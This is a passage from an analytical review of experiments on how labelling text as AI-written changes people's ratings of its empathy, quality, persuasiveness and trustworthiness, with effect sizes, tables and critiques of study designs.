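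These differences aren't strictly label effects, because the AI answered each person's own story, so participants didn't all read the same text. Random assignment should even out most differences between the stories, but not those the label itself caused. Participants saw the label before they began writing, and some may have written a flatter story for a machine than they would have for a person, which could have drawn a flatter reply.

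Another study tested the components of empathy separately. According to The Justice, the researchers prompted ChatGPT to write three kinds of reply. Cognitive replies used phrases such as "it seems like you're very angry or sad", affective replies shared the person's feelings, and motivational replies offered support, as in "I'm here for you". Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that participants gave the cognitive replies almost the same scores whether they were labelled as human or AI. They rated the affective and motivational replies as more empathic when they thought a person had written them.

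This is the best evidence for the view, because a general dislike of AI should have lowered the scores of all three kinds of reply. It is slightly odd, though, because the supposed human was an anonymous participant in an online study who wasn't going to "be there" for anyone either. Participants may have thought that a stranger could at least mean what they wrote.

Some participants who saw the human label suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped with the reply. The more they suspected it, the less empathic they found the reply. This fits the idea that ratings depend on the source people believe as well as the one they are told. But the researchers didn't assign these suspicions at random, and a reply that felt generic could have caused both the suspicion and the low score.

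Rubin and colleagues also asked people to choose between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human. They said they wanted someone who could truly understand them, care, and share their emotions. Some would wait even if the person only read their story and never answered.

The two-year figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the other 60% took the chatbot. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier draft that covered five of the studies, also found no differences in people's choices between the waiting times. If people had really been weighing the wait, two years should have put off many more of them than a short delay. They seem to have been stating a principle more than reporting what they would give up.

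### A small replication

Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the first study as a class project, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the replies. She recruited 348 people and analysed 272, after removing 66 who failed an attention check and ten whose story or reply was unsuitable. Her data are independent of the first study, but her method is not entirely, because Rubin gave her feedback on the design.

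The main result replicated. The human label raised empathy ratings by d = 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. With so few participants, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, so this doesn't show that the effect has grown. The result for mutual warmth, energy and trust was also close to the original, at 0.37 compared with 0.43.

The more detailed findings are less secure. The label significantly affected ratings of affective and motivational empathy but not of cognitive empathy (p = 0.078), which is the pattern Perry would expect. However, a significant result on one measure and a nonsignificant result on another don't prove that the label affected the two measures differently. Participants who saw the human label tended to give lower ratings the more they suspected AI help. This trend did not differ significantly from the one among participants who saw the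 AI label and were asked about human help, but a sample this size could easily miss a difference.

Zhao's averages also raise a problem for the strictest version of the view, that a reply can't be empathic unless someone felt something. If these raters had held that view, the AI-labelled replies should have scored close to zero for empathy. In her statistical output, the replies averaged 8.5 out of 10 under the AI label and 9.2 under the human label. The raters seem to have based most of their score on the wording and added a little when they thought a person had written it.

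### Receiving comfort and judging it

Participants in both projects rated replies to their own troubles, so they could judge whether they felt supported. A third party could only judge something like whether the reply was well written or would help. If a recipient feels less supported once she knows an AI wrote the reply, the lower score she gives for feeling supported is accurate.

Perry's critics also have a reason to want recipients to know the source of a reply when they rate it. In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) grant that AI only simulates empathy but think its words could still improve people's lives, and they ask how those words make people feel. If an AI label makes people feel worse about a reply, a blind rating will overstate how much the reply helps someone who knows its source.

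*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) first showed that AI authorship and an AI label can affect recipients in opposite ways. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, under a true or false label. Bing Chat's replies made them feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were true, the two effects roughly cancelled, and people felt equally heard by both sources. In a follow-up, third-party raters found that the AI's replies focused on emotional support more than practical suggestions, which may be why they made people feel more heard.

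Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, studied onlookers instead. Across four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person. They rated how compassionate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and picked the one that better addressed the experience. Two of the experiments hid the sources from some raters and truthfully named them to others:

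| Human writers | AI's lead in compassion, sources hidden | AI's lead, sources named | AI reply preferred, sources hidden | AI reply preferred, sources named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, selected for their good replies | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |

Onlookers still rated the AI's replies higher when they knew the sources, even against replies from trained volunteers, but naming the sources cut the AI's lead in compassion by more than half. In the experiment with physicians' answers, naming the sources cut the chatbot's lead by less than a third, and Festor and colleagues found only limited evidence that labels affected onlookers' ratings of relationship advice.

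The evidence that labels matter more to recipients than to onlookers is only suggestive. The AI's lead disappeared among Yin and colleagues' recipients and survived among the onlookers, but the studies used different texts, models and questions, and none randomly assigned people to receive a reply or read someone else's. Onlookers who rate a reply as "compassionate" may also be judging the writer as well as the wording.

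### Choosing a human while rating AI higher

In these experiments, apart from Rubin and colleagues' studies of waiting, the researchers decided whose replies people would read. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, instead let people choose a source and then rate its reply. In three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. Each time, they picked a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source.

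They picked the human deck 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies as better and said those replies made them feel more comforted, cared for and validated. On a seven-point scale, the AI's replies scored more than 0.8 points higher in the first two studies, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. The difference fell to about 0.2 in the third study, which used human replies selected for quality or written by crisis responders.

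In the fourth study, 148 people each described six experiences from their own lives and chose a human or an AI to respond to each, knowing that they would later receive two of the replies. They chose a human 58.4% of the time but again rated the AI's replies about a quarter of a point higher.

Wenger and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but people may be judging different things when they choose and when they rate. People choose before they have read anything, so they can only go by the source, but they rate after reading the reply. A person might sensibly want a human to hear about her father's death and also notice that the human's reply was clumsy.

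Participants' choice of source also affects the ratings. They rated AI replies only for the situations in which they had picked AI, and they may have picked it where they expected it to do well. The comparison in the fourth study uses only the 119 people who had chosen each source at least once and came back to rate both replies. This excludes anyone who refused AI every time, and those people probably objected to it most.

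Even so, two of the results don't fit Perry's view well. If machine sympathy were no sympathy at all, people should have chosen humans far more often than 58% of the time, although some probably tried the AI out of curiosity. The results on effort fit even less well. As Perry would expect, participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, and in two of the studies this link was clearly stronger for human replies. But in all four studies they thought the AI had put in *more* effort than the humans. They may have been judging how much work such a reply would take a person. Either way, they don't seem to have marked the AI down for writing replies easily.

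Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review the wider literature in *AI-Generated Empathy* and find the same pattern. Readers rate AI's language as more empathic than people's, but they rate a text as less empathic when they think it came from AI, and they still tend to prefer empathy from humans. Perry and Inzlicht, who disagree about the value of AI empathy, both co-wrote the review and agree on these findings.

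APS Observer's *Teaching* says the review covers 23 studies, many of them of brief exchanges, and gives two of the review's explanations for the lower ratings. People may mistrust machines in general, or they may mark AI down because it can't feel or care. General mistrust looks like a bias that blinding should remove, but AI's inability to care is Perry's reason for treating the source as part of what is being rated. A lower overall score doesn't show which of these reasons a rater had.

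### Does this view excuse prejudice?

If raters may count the source, it is hard to see why they may not count anything else they like about the author. A patient who finds the same advice less caring when it is signed by a doctor with a foreign name could also say that the author is part of what she is rating. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) makes a related objection, that Perry simply assumes that only human activities are valuable to humans. It adds that the recipient's attitude can't settle what empathy is worth, since a parent's empathy keeps its value even when the child doubts that it is genuine.

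The best reply is that a fact about the author should count only if it is true and the quality being rated depends on it. A foreign name is no evidence about whether a doctor cares, so the patient's lower score is prejudice, but whether the author can care does affect how caring the reply is. In the example of the parent, the empathy is valuable because the parent does care, whatever the child believes, which supports this version of the view. By the same standard, if some future AI did care about people, rating it lower for being an AI would be a mistake.

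This reply also limits Perry's argument, because the quality being rated isn't always the one she has in mind. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A chatbot can meet this definition, and marking it down for feeling nothing holds it to a stricter standard than clinicians. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) makes the standard depend on the use, contrasting an AI care assistant with therapy, where it is essential that patients feel truly cared for. If researchers ask only "how empathic is this?", each rater has to choose a definition.

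Some measured effects are unjustified whether or not the source counts as part of what is being rated. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (2026) describes a study in which people rated therapy transcripts from humans and AI. Once they knew which were which, they scored the human transcripts higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. A lower empathy score for the AI may be reasonable, since no one felt anything. But the source of a factual statement doesn't change whether it is correct, so the label was at best a clue to accuracy for raters who couldn't check the facts.

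## The view that labels matter little beside the text itself

Some researchers think readers respond mostly to the text itself. On their view, an AI label shifts ratings a little in some settings and not at all in others, and this effect is shrinking as people get used to AI. If they are right, it matters less whether a lower score under an AI label is an error or a fair judgment. The experiment with physicians' and chatbot answers gives this view some support, because whether a physician or a chatbot actually wrote an answer affected its empathy ratings two to three times as much as the label did.

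### Relationship advice under swapped labels

Before their first experiment, Festor and colleagues predicted that readers' ratings of the quality of relationship advice would depend only on the label, not on who actually wrote it. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant rated five, all under the same label or all without one.

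Among the 641 participants in the final sample, GPT-4's advice scored higher for quality (d = 0.41), for detecting the friend's emotions (0.50) and for wanting to engage with them (0.34). On a fourth rating, whether the writer seemed to share the friend's emotions, the two sources scored about the same. The label's effect did not meet the researchers' threshold of p < 0.01 on any of the four ratings. The effect on quality came closest, at p = 0.038, which would meet the usual 5% standard.

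Nearly a third of the original participants had misremembered their instructions, so the label may have been too easy to miss. For the second experiment, with a final sample of 500, the researchers dropped the unlabelled group and repeated the label on every page beside a small icon of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered quality ratings by d = 0.26, against a source effect of 0.53:

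| Actual source | Human label | AI label | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.95 | 0.18 |

GPT-4's advice was rated an average of 0.57 points higher than the human advice when both carried the same label, and the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 0.29. If every label were true, GPT-4 would lead by 3.95 − 3.67 = 0.28, about half as much. The AI label seems to have lowered ratings of the human advice more than those of GPT-4's, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

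Festor and colleagues conclude that there was only "limited" evidence of a bias against AI-labelled text. That is a fair reading of the first experiment but hard to defend for the second, in which the AI label lowered all four ratings. Two of the drops passed the strict significance threshold, and the other two had p-values of 0.012 and 0.04. The label clearly changed the rating for sharing the friend's emotions, while the real author made no difference, which is the reverse of what this view predicts. The drop in the quality rating is also about as large as the creative-writing penalty that Raj and colleagues found hard to remove. The two experiments do show that GPT-4's advice was good enough to stay ahead even when labelled as AI.

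The size of GPT-4's lead depends on which human texts it was compared with. The researchers had picked the 50 pieces from each source that earlier readers found most human-sounding, which were not necessarily the best. When Wenger and colleagues switched to better human replies, the AI's lead in their studies shrank sharply. A researcher can therefore make the label look minor by choosing texts that differ widely in quality, or important by choosing texts of similar quality.

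A better argument for the text comes from how much individual pieces of advice differ. In the second experiment, differences between texts accounted for about 18% of the variation in quality ratings and differences between raters for about 26%. The label's share can be worked out from its effect size, assuming two groups of equal size:

share = d² / (d² + 4) = 0.26² / (0.26² + 4) ≈ 1.7%

By this measure, which piece of advice someone read mattered about ten times as much as its label. Knowing the label would hardly help predict an individual rating.

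### A small average with a wide spread

The broadest evidence comes from research on consumers. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favorably to AI than to a human in the same role (d = −0.21, 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14).

It is a poor guide to what any particular experiment will find, though. For that we need a prediction interval, which is the range where the true effect in a new study would be expected to fall. The true effects in this collection have a standard deviation of about 0.50, and the average itself has a standard error of 0.04, so the 95% prediction interval is:

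−0.21 ± 1.97 × √(0.50² + 0.04²) ≈ −1.20 to 0.78

If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI and more than a quarter are penalties larger than 0.5. Some of this variation is linked to the type of AI and the field in which it is used. The average was −0.83 for robots and −0.24 for algorithms, and it was −0.45 in law and public safety but −0.12 in business operations. People also responded worse to AI than to a human expert (−0.27), but about equally to AI and a human non-expert (0.01). The non-expert result doesn't fully apply to writing, because the creative-writing penalty appeared even when the supposed human author was an anonymous survey participant.

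Most of this collection probably has little to do with rating writing. About 90% of the effects come from experiments that used only text to present the situation to participants. Someone who reads a paragraph about an algorithm that approves loans is judging the algorithm, not the writing. The analysis has no separate category for ratings of writing, so the exact share is unknown. The studies also stop in 2023, when experiments with ChatGPT had just begun to appear.

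Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, reviewed 47 studies of AI in journalism. They found no consistent penalty, and most of the results they could extract showed no difference between news attributed to AI and news attributed to people. Readers seemed more sceptical when a disclosure implied full automation and mentioned no human oversight. This may help explain why disclosure did no harm in Keenan and colleagues' experiment with research blogs, where the AI label also told readers that the authors had reviewed the blog and took full responsibility for it.

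But a collection of non-significant results is weak evidence against a small effect. An experiment needs about 270 readers per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of d = 0.24. Todasco and Cesare had about 80 per label, which would give them roughly a one-in-three chance. Even if the penalty were real, most experiments of that size would yield a non-significant result.

### Whether the effect is fading

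Zehnle and colleagues also found that people's responses to AI have become less negative over time. The change is largest between the late 2010s and the 2020s:

| Publication date | All responses | Judgments, such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onward | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In recent studies, the penalty has disappeared for judgments of competence and performance. The average was −0.33 before 2010 and −0.47 in the early 2010s, so the penalty fell sharply after 2020 rather than declining steadily.

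But researchers in 2016 and 2022 asked different people about different machines doing different jobs. If later researchers studied fewer robots and more recommendation software, the average would shrink even if nobody's attitude had changed. Once people's dislike of AI was well known, researchers may also have lost interest in showing it and started looking for exceptions.

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), a second meta-analysis with the same difficulty, combined 943 effects from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. The overall correlation was −0.127, equivalent to a d of about −0.26, which is close to the other estimate. The penalty weakened over time for chatbots and algorithms but not for robots. For chatbots and algorithms, however, publication year overlapped so much with other study features that the researchers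 had to remove it from their main analysis and test it separately. Their search ended in June 2023. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Gelbrich and colleagues offer some support for the case that effects are small. Customers rated automated agents as less warm (a correlation of −0.23) and less competent (−0.14) than human ones. But the correlations for what customers did, such as choosing an agent or buying something, were between −0.01 and −0.04 and could not be distinguished from zero. If the same holds for text, readers might rate an AI author lower but still read the article.

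Zehnle and colleagues similarly report that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but their separate comparisons support this only weakly. The average effect was −0.14 when researchers measured behaviour and −0.23 when they didn't, and −0.16 when participants' answers had real consequences for them and −0.22 otherwise. But the effect was stronger in field settings (−0.25) than elsewhere (−0.21), and none of these three differences was statistically significant. The penalty was significantly larger when the same person responded to both an AI and a human (−0.38) than when each person responded to only one (−0.19; p = 0.04). People seem to react more to an AI label when they have a human one to compare it with.

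The label's effect could also come to look smaller as AI text improves. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a research organisation, reviewed experiments on AI-generated misinformation. According to *New Synthesis Report*, a summary on the Social Science Research Council's website, the more recent studies report higher perceived accuracy and credibility for AI-generated text. If the source effect grows while readers' dislike of the label stays the same, the label will matter less by comparison.

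### Messages that changed minds

In the best single experiment for this view, Gallegos and colleagues gave Americans a message of about 100 words, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They chose topics on which few people have firm views, to leave room for persuasion. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and moved an average of 9.74 points towards the message's position.

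Support rose by 9.4 points when the message was credited to an expert AI model, 10.7 when credited to a human policy expert and 9.4 when it had no label. The differences between the three groups were not significant. Most readers who saw a label believed it, so they did not just overlook the labels.

The result does not rule out an effect of the AI label. Compared with the human label, it reduced the message's effect by an estimated 1.04 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 2.89 to an increase of 0.80. A reduction of 2.89 points would be more than a quarter of the message's effect. The comparison with unlabelled messages gives more support to the view that labels matter little, with an estimated increase of 0.11 points and an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Among older participants, the AI label reduced the effect by about three points compared with the human label. Both labels also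 described the author as an expert, so a message labelled only "AI-generated" might have had less effect.

The ten-point shift compares the same people's answers before and after reading a message, so setting it against the one-point label difference does not show that text matters ten times as much. Festor and colleagues' source effect compares one text with another, and two competent messages about college athletes might differ by only a point or two. Participants also saw their earlier answer when they gave the second, which may have encouraged some to change it.

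The bigger problem is that a persuasion score measures how much a reader's opinion of the policy changed, while a rating measures her opinion of the text. One of the messages cited an estimate that the average college football player has a market value of $178,000 a year. A reader who believes that figure may become more supportive of paying college athletes and still find the message flat and mechanical. Gallegos and colleagues themselves cite earlier research showing that ratings of political messages don't necessarily match how persuasive the messages are. So their result doesn't show whether an AI label lowers ratings of quality, warmth or enjoyment.

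Gallegos and colleagues did ask for one rating of the text, its accuracy. Their fuller results give averages of 63.5 out of 100 under the AI label, 64.8 under the human label and 63.9 with no label. The difference between the AI and human labels is a d of about 0.07, with a rough interval from −0.05 to 0.19. That makes a penalty of 0.24 unlikely for this rating and these messages, although *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the opposite for other material.

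The effect of an AI label probably depends on how the text persuades. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on social media posts with AI-made images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph persuades people because it seems to record something that happened, and the label removes that reason to believe it. A statistic from a named organisation is no weaker when an AI cites it. By the same reasoning, an AI label should weaken an eyewitness account more than a policy argument, and Gallegos and colleagues expect larger penalties if AI starts to imitate personal appeals.

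We also can't assume that behaviour is always less sensitive to the source than ratings are. Customers in the marketing studies rated automated agents lower than human ones and behaved much the same towards both. But Wenger and colleagues' participants mostly chose a human, even though they rated AI's sympathy higher.

### What a small average can hide

A label's average effect can be near zero even when the label affects some readers' ratings. Todasco and Cesare found no reliable average effect on how willing readers were to recommend their stories, but the effect varied with readers' attitudes to AI. For each standard deviation a reader's attitude fell below average, AI-labelled stories scored about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, relative to human-labelled ones. The gap disappeared among readers who liked AI.

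Some tasks also produce much larger effects. In *Human or machine?*, a study of people revising translations, participants scored the translations 12.35 out of 15 when they were labeled as AI and 13.67 when they were labeled as human. The reported effect size is d = 0.65, about three times the average in the consumer research. Participants also made more changes to the translations labeled as AI, an average of 7.5 compared with 6.4.

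An AI label that lowers a text's ratings by only d = 0.2 can still decide a close comparison, but it matters little when one text is clearly better. If two answers are equally good, a random rating of either has a 50% chance of beating a random rating of the other. Labeling one of them as AI would cut its chance to about 44%. If that answer had started with a lead of d = 0.5, the label would cut its chance from about 64% to 58%, so it would still be more likely to win.

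Close cases can be common, as they were in the relationship advice. Differences between texts made up 18% of the variation in ratings, so a typical text was about 0.43 standard deviations from the average. The label effect, at 0.26 standard deviations, is more than half of that. If an average piece of advice were labeled as AI and all the others kept a human label, it would fall to about the 27th percentile. The label could therefore move a text past nearly a quarter of the others, even though it explains under 2% of the variation in individual ratings.

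### What would show a real decline

To find out whether the label effect is fading, researchers would need to run the same experiment every year with the same texts, labels and questions, and new participants recruited the same way. Gallegos and colleagues recommend repeating their study because their data come from July 2024 and attitudes to AI may have changed since. An unlabelled group would also help, if researchers ask its members who they think wrote the text.

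Zhao's repeat of the empathy experiment comes closest so far. It showed no sign of a decline, but her sample was small and a newer model wrote the replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.24 to 0.12 between two years, researchers would need about 2,200 readers under each label in each year. Several yearly rounds would make a steady trend easier to detect with fewer readers in each round.

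A second set of texts, written each year by the models people are then using, would be worth testing alongside the first. If the label effect shrinks for the old texts, readers have changed their attitude to the label, but if it shrinks only for the new ones, the cause has more to do with the writing.

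## Whether an AI label lowers trust, and trust in what

Researchers who ask whether AI labels lower trust get conflicting answers, partly because they use the word "trust" for at least four different judgments. Suppose a hospital emails its patients a page of advice about back pain, with a note that a doctor wrote it using ChatGPT. A patient who reads the note might:

- doubt that the statements on the page are accurate
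- believe them but decide not to follow the advice
- think less of the doctor for using ChatGPT
- lose confidence in the hospital

A patient can make one of these judgments without the others. For example, she may do the stretches her doctor recommended and still think the doctor was lazy.

In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,970 people the same human-written health article, with or without a line saying that AI tools had helped create it. Participants rated its trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality, and how likely they were to share it. The line lowered their ratings overall by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, but this result doesn't show how much of the drop was a loss of trust.

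### Belief that a statement is accurate

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* has the best sample for this question. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses, whereas most experiments on AI labels use volunteers from online platforms. Participants read a short article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The rest saw no label.

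The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also lowered interest in learning more about the policy, basic income, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy and concern about online misinformation changed by only 0.022 and 0.014 points, both well within the range of chance.

The effect may partly reflect how unfamiliar people were with AI in mid-2024. Half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and 53% of them said they had heard only a little about it, nothing at all, or weren't sure. The label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among people who read the explanation. Given the average effect, this means the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues had predicted the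 opposite, and this was one of several interactions they tested, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

They warn that labels could undermine trust in accurate information. That is possible, but the experiment used a single policy topic and didn't vary the article's accuracy, so it can't show whether the label made readers' beliefs more or less correct. The BBC layout also gave readers of the unlabelled version some reason to assume that a journalist had checked the facts. The label removed that reason, so a small loss of confidence seems reasonable.

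### Willingness to follow advice

A person can think medical advice is probably right and still not follow it, because a mistake could hurt her. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, by Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde, reports the early experiments on this. In the first experiment, an AI label lowered ratings of the advice's reliability (d = 0.28) and empathy, and so did labeling the advice as coming from a human working with AI.

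The second experiment by Reis and colleagues, with 1,230 people in the UK, also asked participants how willing they were to follow the advice. Willingness was lower under both labels that mentioned AI than under the human label, by at least d = 0.31. Participants could also save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% did so under the human label, 19% under the AI label and 23% under the combined label, but these differences could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that saving a link shows curiosity more than reliance. Stated willingness is also an imperfect measure, because participants were reading about other people's medical problems.

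ChatGPT had drafted all of the advice and a physician had edited it, so the combined label was the true one. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites other experiments with such labels. In some, people trusted a physician who used AI about as much as one who didn't, and in others they trusted the physician less.

Later work suggests that the label affects people's opinion of the adviser more than their opinion of the advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 US adults that health advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They asked separately about the advice and its source:

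| Question | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the source competent? (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Is the advice credible? (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Should the patient take it? (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |

The gap in rated competence between the human nurse and the AI nurse is d = 0.58. A rough conversion from the published standard errors gives gaps of about 0.36 for the credibility of the advice and 0.24 for whether the patient should take it. The label's effect on rated competence is thus more than twice its effect on whether the patient should take the advice, so a study that asked only about the source would have overstated how much the label matters for the decision to act.

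Whether accurate advice was surprising affected its credibility about as much as the label did. Some participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was also accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The surprising advice scored 3.12 for credibility and the expected advice 3.46, and the gap was wider for chest pain than for diet.

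People's trust in the human alternative matters too. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18) and, if anything, the human nurse as less competent. For people who distrust clinicians, an AI label may reduce trust only slightly or even increase it.

An experiment by König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, seems to contradict these results. They gave 774 German adults a short nutrition text by ChatGPT, with or without a note below it naming the author. The note had no significant effect on trustworthiness ratings or on people's intention to follow the advice. But only 41.5% of those who saw the note remembered it. If it lowered trust by d = 0.28 among those people and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be about 0.12. The sample was planned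 to detect an effect of 0.2, so the study could easily have missed it. Landrum and colleagues, by contrast, immediately removed anyone who could not identify the source. The two results could both be right if Landrum's describes readers who notice a label and König's describes readers in general.

### Trust in the person who discloses

Disclosing AI use can lower trust in the person who discloses it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that this happened in all 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it, didn't prevent the drop.

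Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in a proper and accepted way. The journal that published the experiments adds in its summary, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, that the effect goes beyond a general dislike of algorithms and occurs whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, examined this explanation more closely. Its 94 participants imagined working at a warehouse and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. They trusted the director less if they learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT (d = 0.46, rough 95% interval 0.05 to 0.87). Participants could believe everything in the notice and still answer "no" to one of the trust questions, which asked if they would be comfortable giving him a critical task without being able to monitor him.

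Participants also found the director's way of working less typical, and thought him less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think that AI use first strikes people as unusual, which makes them question the person's effort and sincerity. They measured these impressions but didn't vary them, so the order is unproven, as they acknowledge. If they are right, the penalty should fade as AI becomes routine at work. But in the 13 earlier experiments, even people who often used AI themselves had less trust in those who disclosed using it, so familiarity alone may not remove the penalty.

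In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's trustworthiness at 3.88 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.66 when the physician used it only for administrative work, and about the same, 3.62, when the physician used it for diagnosis. Doubts about AI's accuracy can't easily explain why the rating was also lower for administrative use.

Readers' reasons for losing trust also depend on what the author was writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues asked 261 people in Japan to rate each text's supposed author before and after disclosing that AI had produced some share of the text. The texts ranged from encyclopedia entries to thank-you letters. Trust in the author fell more as the AI share rose. The drop was also larger for personal letters than for descriptive writing,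 by about a third of a point per question on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the author's competence, however, fell less for personal letters.

The comments help explain this difference. Doubts about credibility and expertise came up 39 times for descriptive texts and 7 times for personal letters, while complaints that AI was inappropriate came up 4 times for descriptive texts and 29 times for letters. So people who lowered their trust in the author of an encyclopedia entry often doubted the author's knowledge, which bears on whether the text is accurate. Those who lowered their trust in the author of a letter more often doubted the author's sincerity, which is a separate question from accuracy.

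### Trust in the outlet

Disclosing that AI wrote a message can make the message less credible without reducing trust in the organization that sent it. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested AI-written public health messages on 1,500 people. When the AI was disclosed up front, readers found the message less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but the institution's credibility did not fall. When readers learned about the AI only afterwards, they found the source much less trustworthy and less transparent.

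The same experiment could therefore support either a yes or a no to the question of whether disclosure lowers trust. The answer also depends on the alternative, because disclosure seems to lose more trust than AI use that nobody discovers, but less than AI use that comes out later. Schilke and Reimann likewise found that trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use. Long's participants didn't suspect AI when they weren't told, which makes it tempting for a publisher not to disclose it.

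UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* warns that public distrust of AI makes it nearly impossible for news organizations to stay credible while publishing around the clock. Long's result gives some reason for optimism, because people can doubt a message without doubting its publisher. But a newspaper that labels dozens of articles a day may lose more trust than an institution that labels one message.

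### When readers have to guess

The main counter-evidence comes from *LLM or Human?*, in which Akpinar and colleagues studied research abstracts. They recruited 69 readers, most with doctorates and nearly all with a good knowledge of language models. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one that a small Llama model had written from the paper, and one in which the model had edited the original. Some readers learned which version they were reading and the others had to guess. Their average trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was:

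| Version | Readers guessed the source | Readers knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Among readers who had to guess who wrote the abstract, trust did not vary significantly with their guess. But only ten of their 98 guesses were that AI had written the whole abstract, which is far too few to show that believing this leaves trust unchanged.

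Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosing the source raises trust even in abstracts written entirely by AI, because trust in them was significantly above zero only when readers knew the source. The averages don't support this, since 0.51 and 0.54 are almost the same. Disclosure went with higher trust mainly where a person had been involved in the writing. AI-written abstracts scored 0.13 higher than human ones when readers had to guess the source, but 0.23 lower when they knew it. With so few readers this could easily be chance, but it looks more like extra trust in human authors than a general benefit of disclosure.

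In their comments, readers who had to guess the source often looked for signs of AI, such as odd phrasing or grammatical mistakes. Those who knew the source wrote more about whether the abstract gave numbers and explained what was new. Akpinar and colleagues describe this as a change from "authenticity detectives" to "quality assessors". Blinding is meant to keep raters focused on the text, but if hiding the source generally has this effect, it could distract them from it.

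However, the researchers had asked the first group to guess the source of each abstract and explain their reasoning. Each reader judged three abstracts, so most would have expected the question after the first. Raters who don't know the source and have no reason to guess it may pay less attention to signs of AI. Testing this would require a third group that is neither told the source nor asked to guess it.

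### What a trust rating should measure

An annotator who rates an answer's trustworthiness three out of five could mean any of the four kinds of trust. A developer who uses the score to train a model probably wants to know whether the answer is accurate and safe to act on. The annotator's opinion of people who use ChatGPT at work would only add error to the score.

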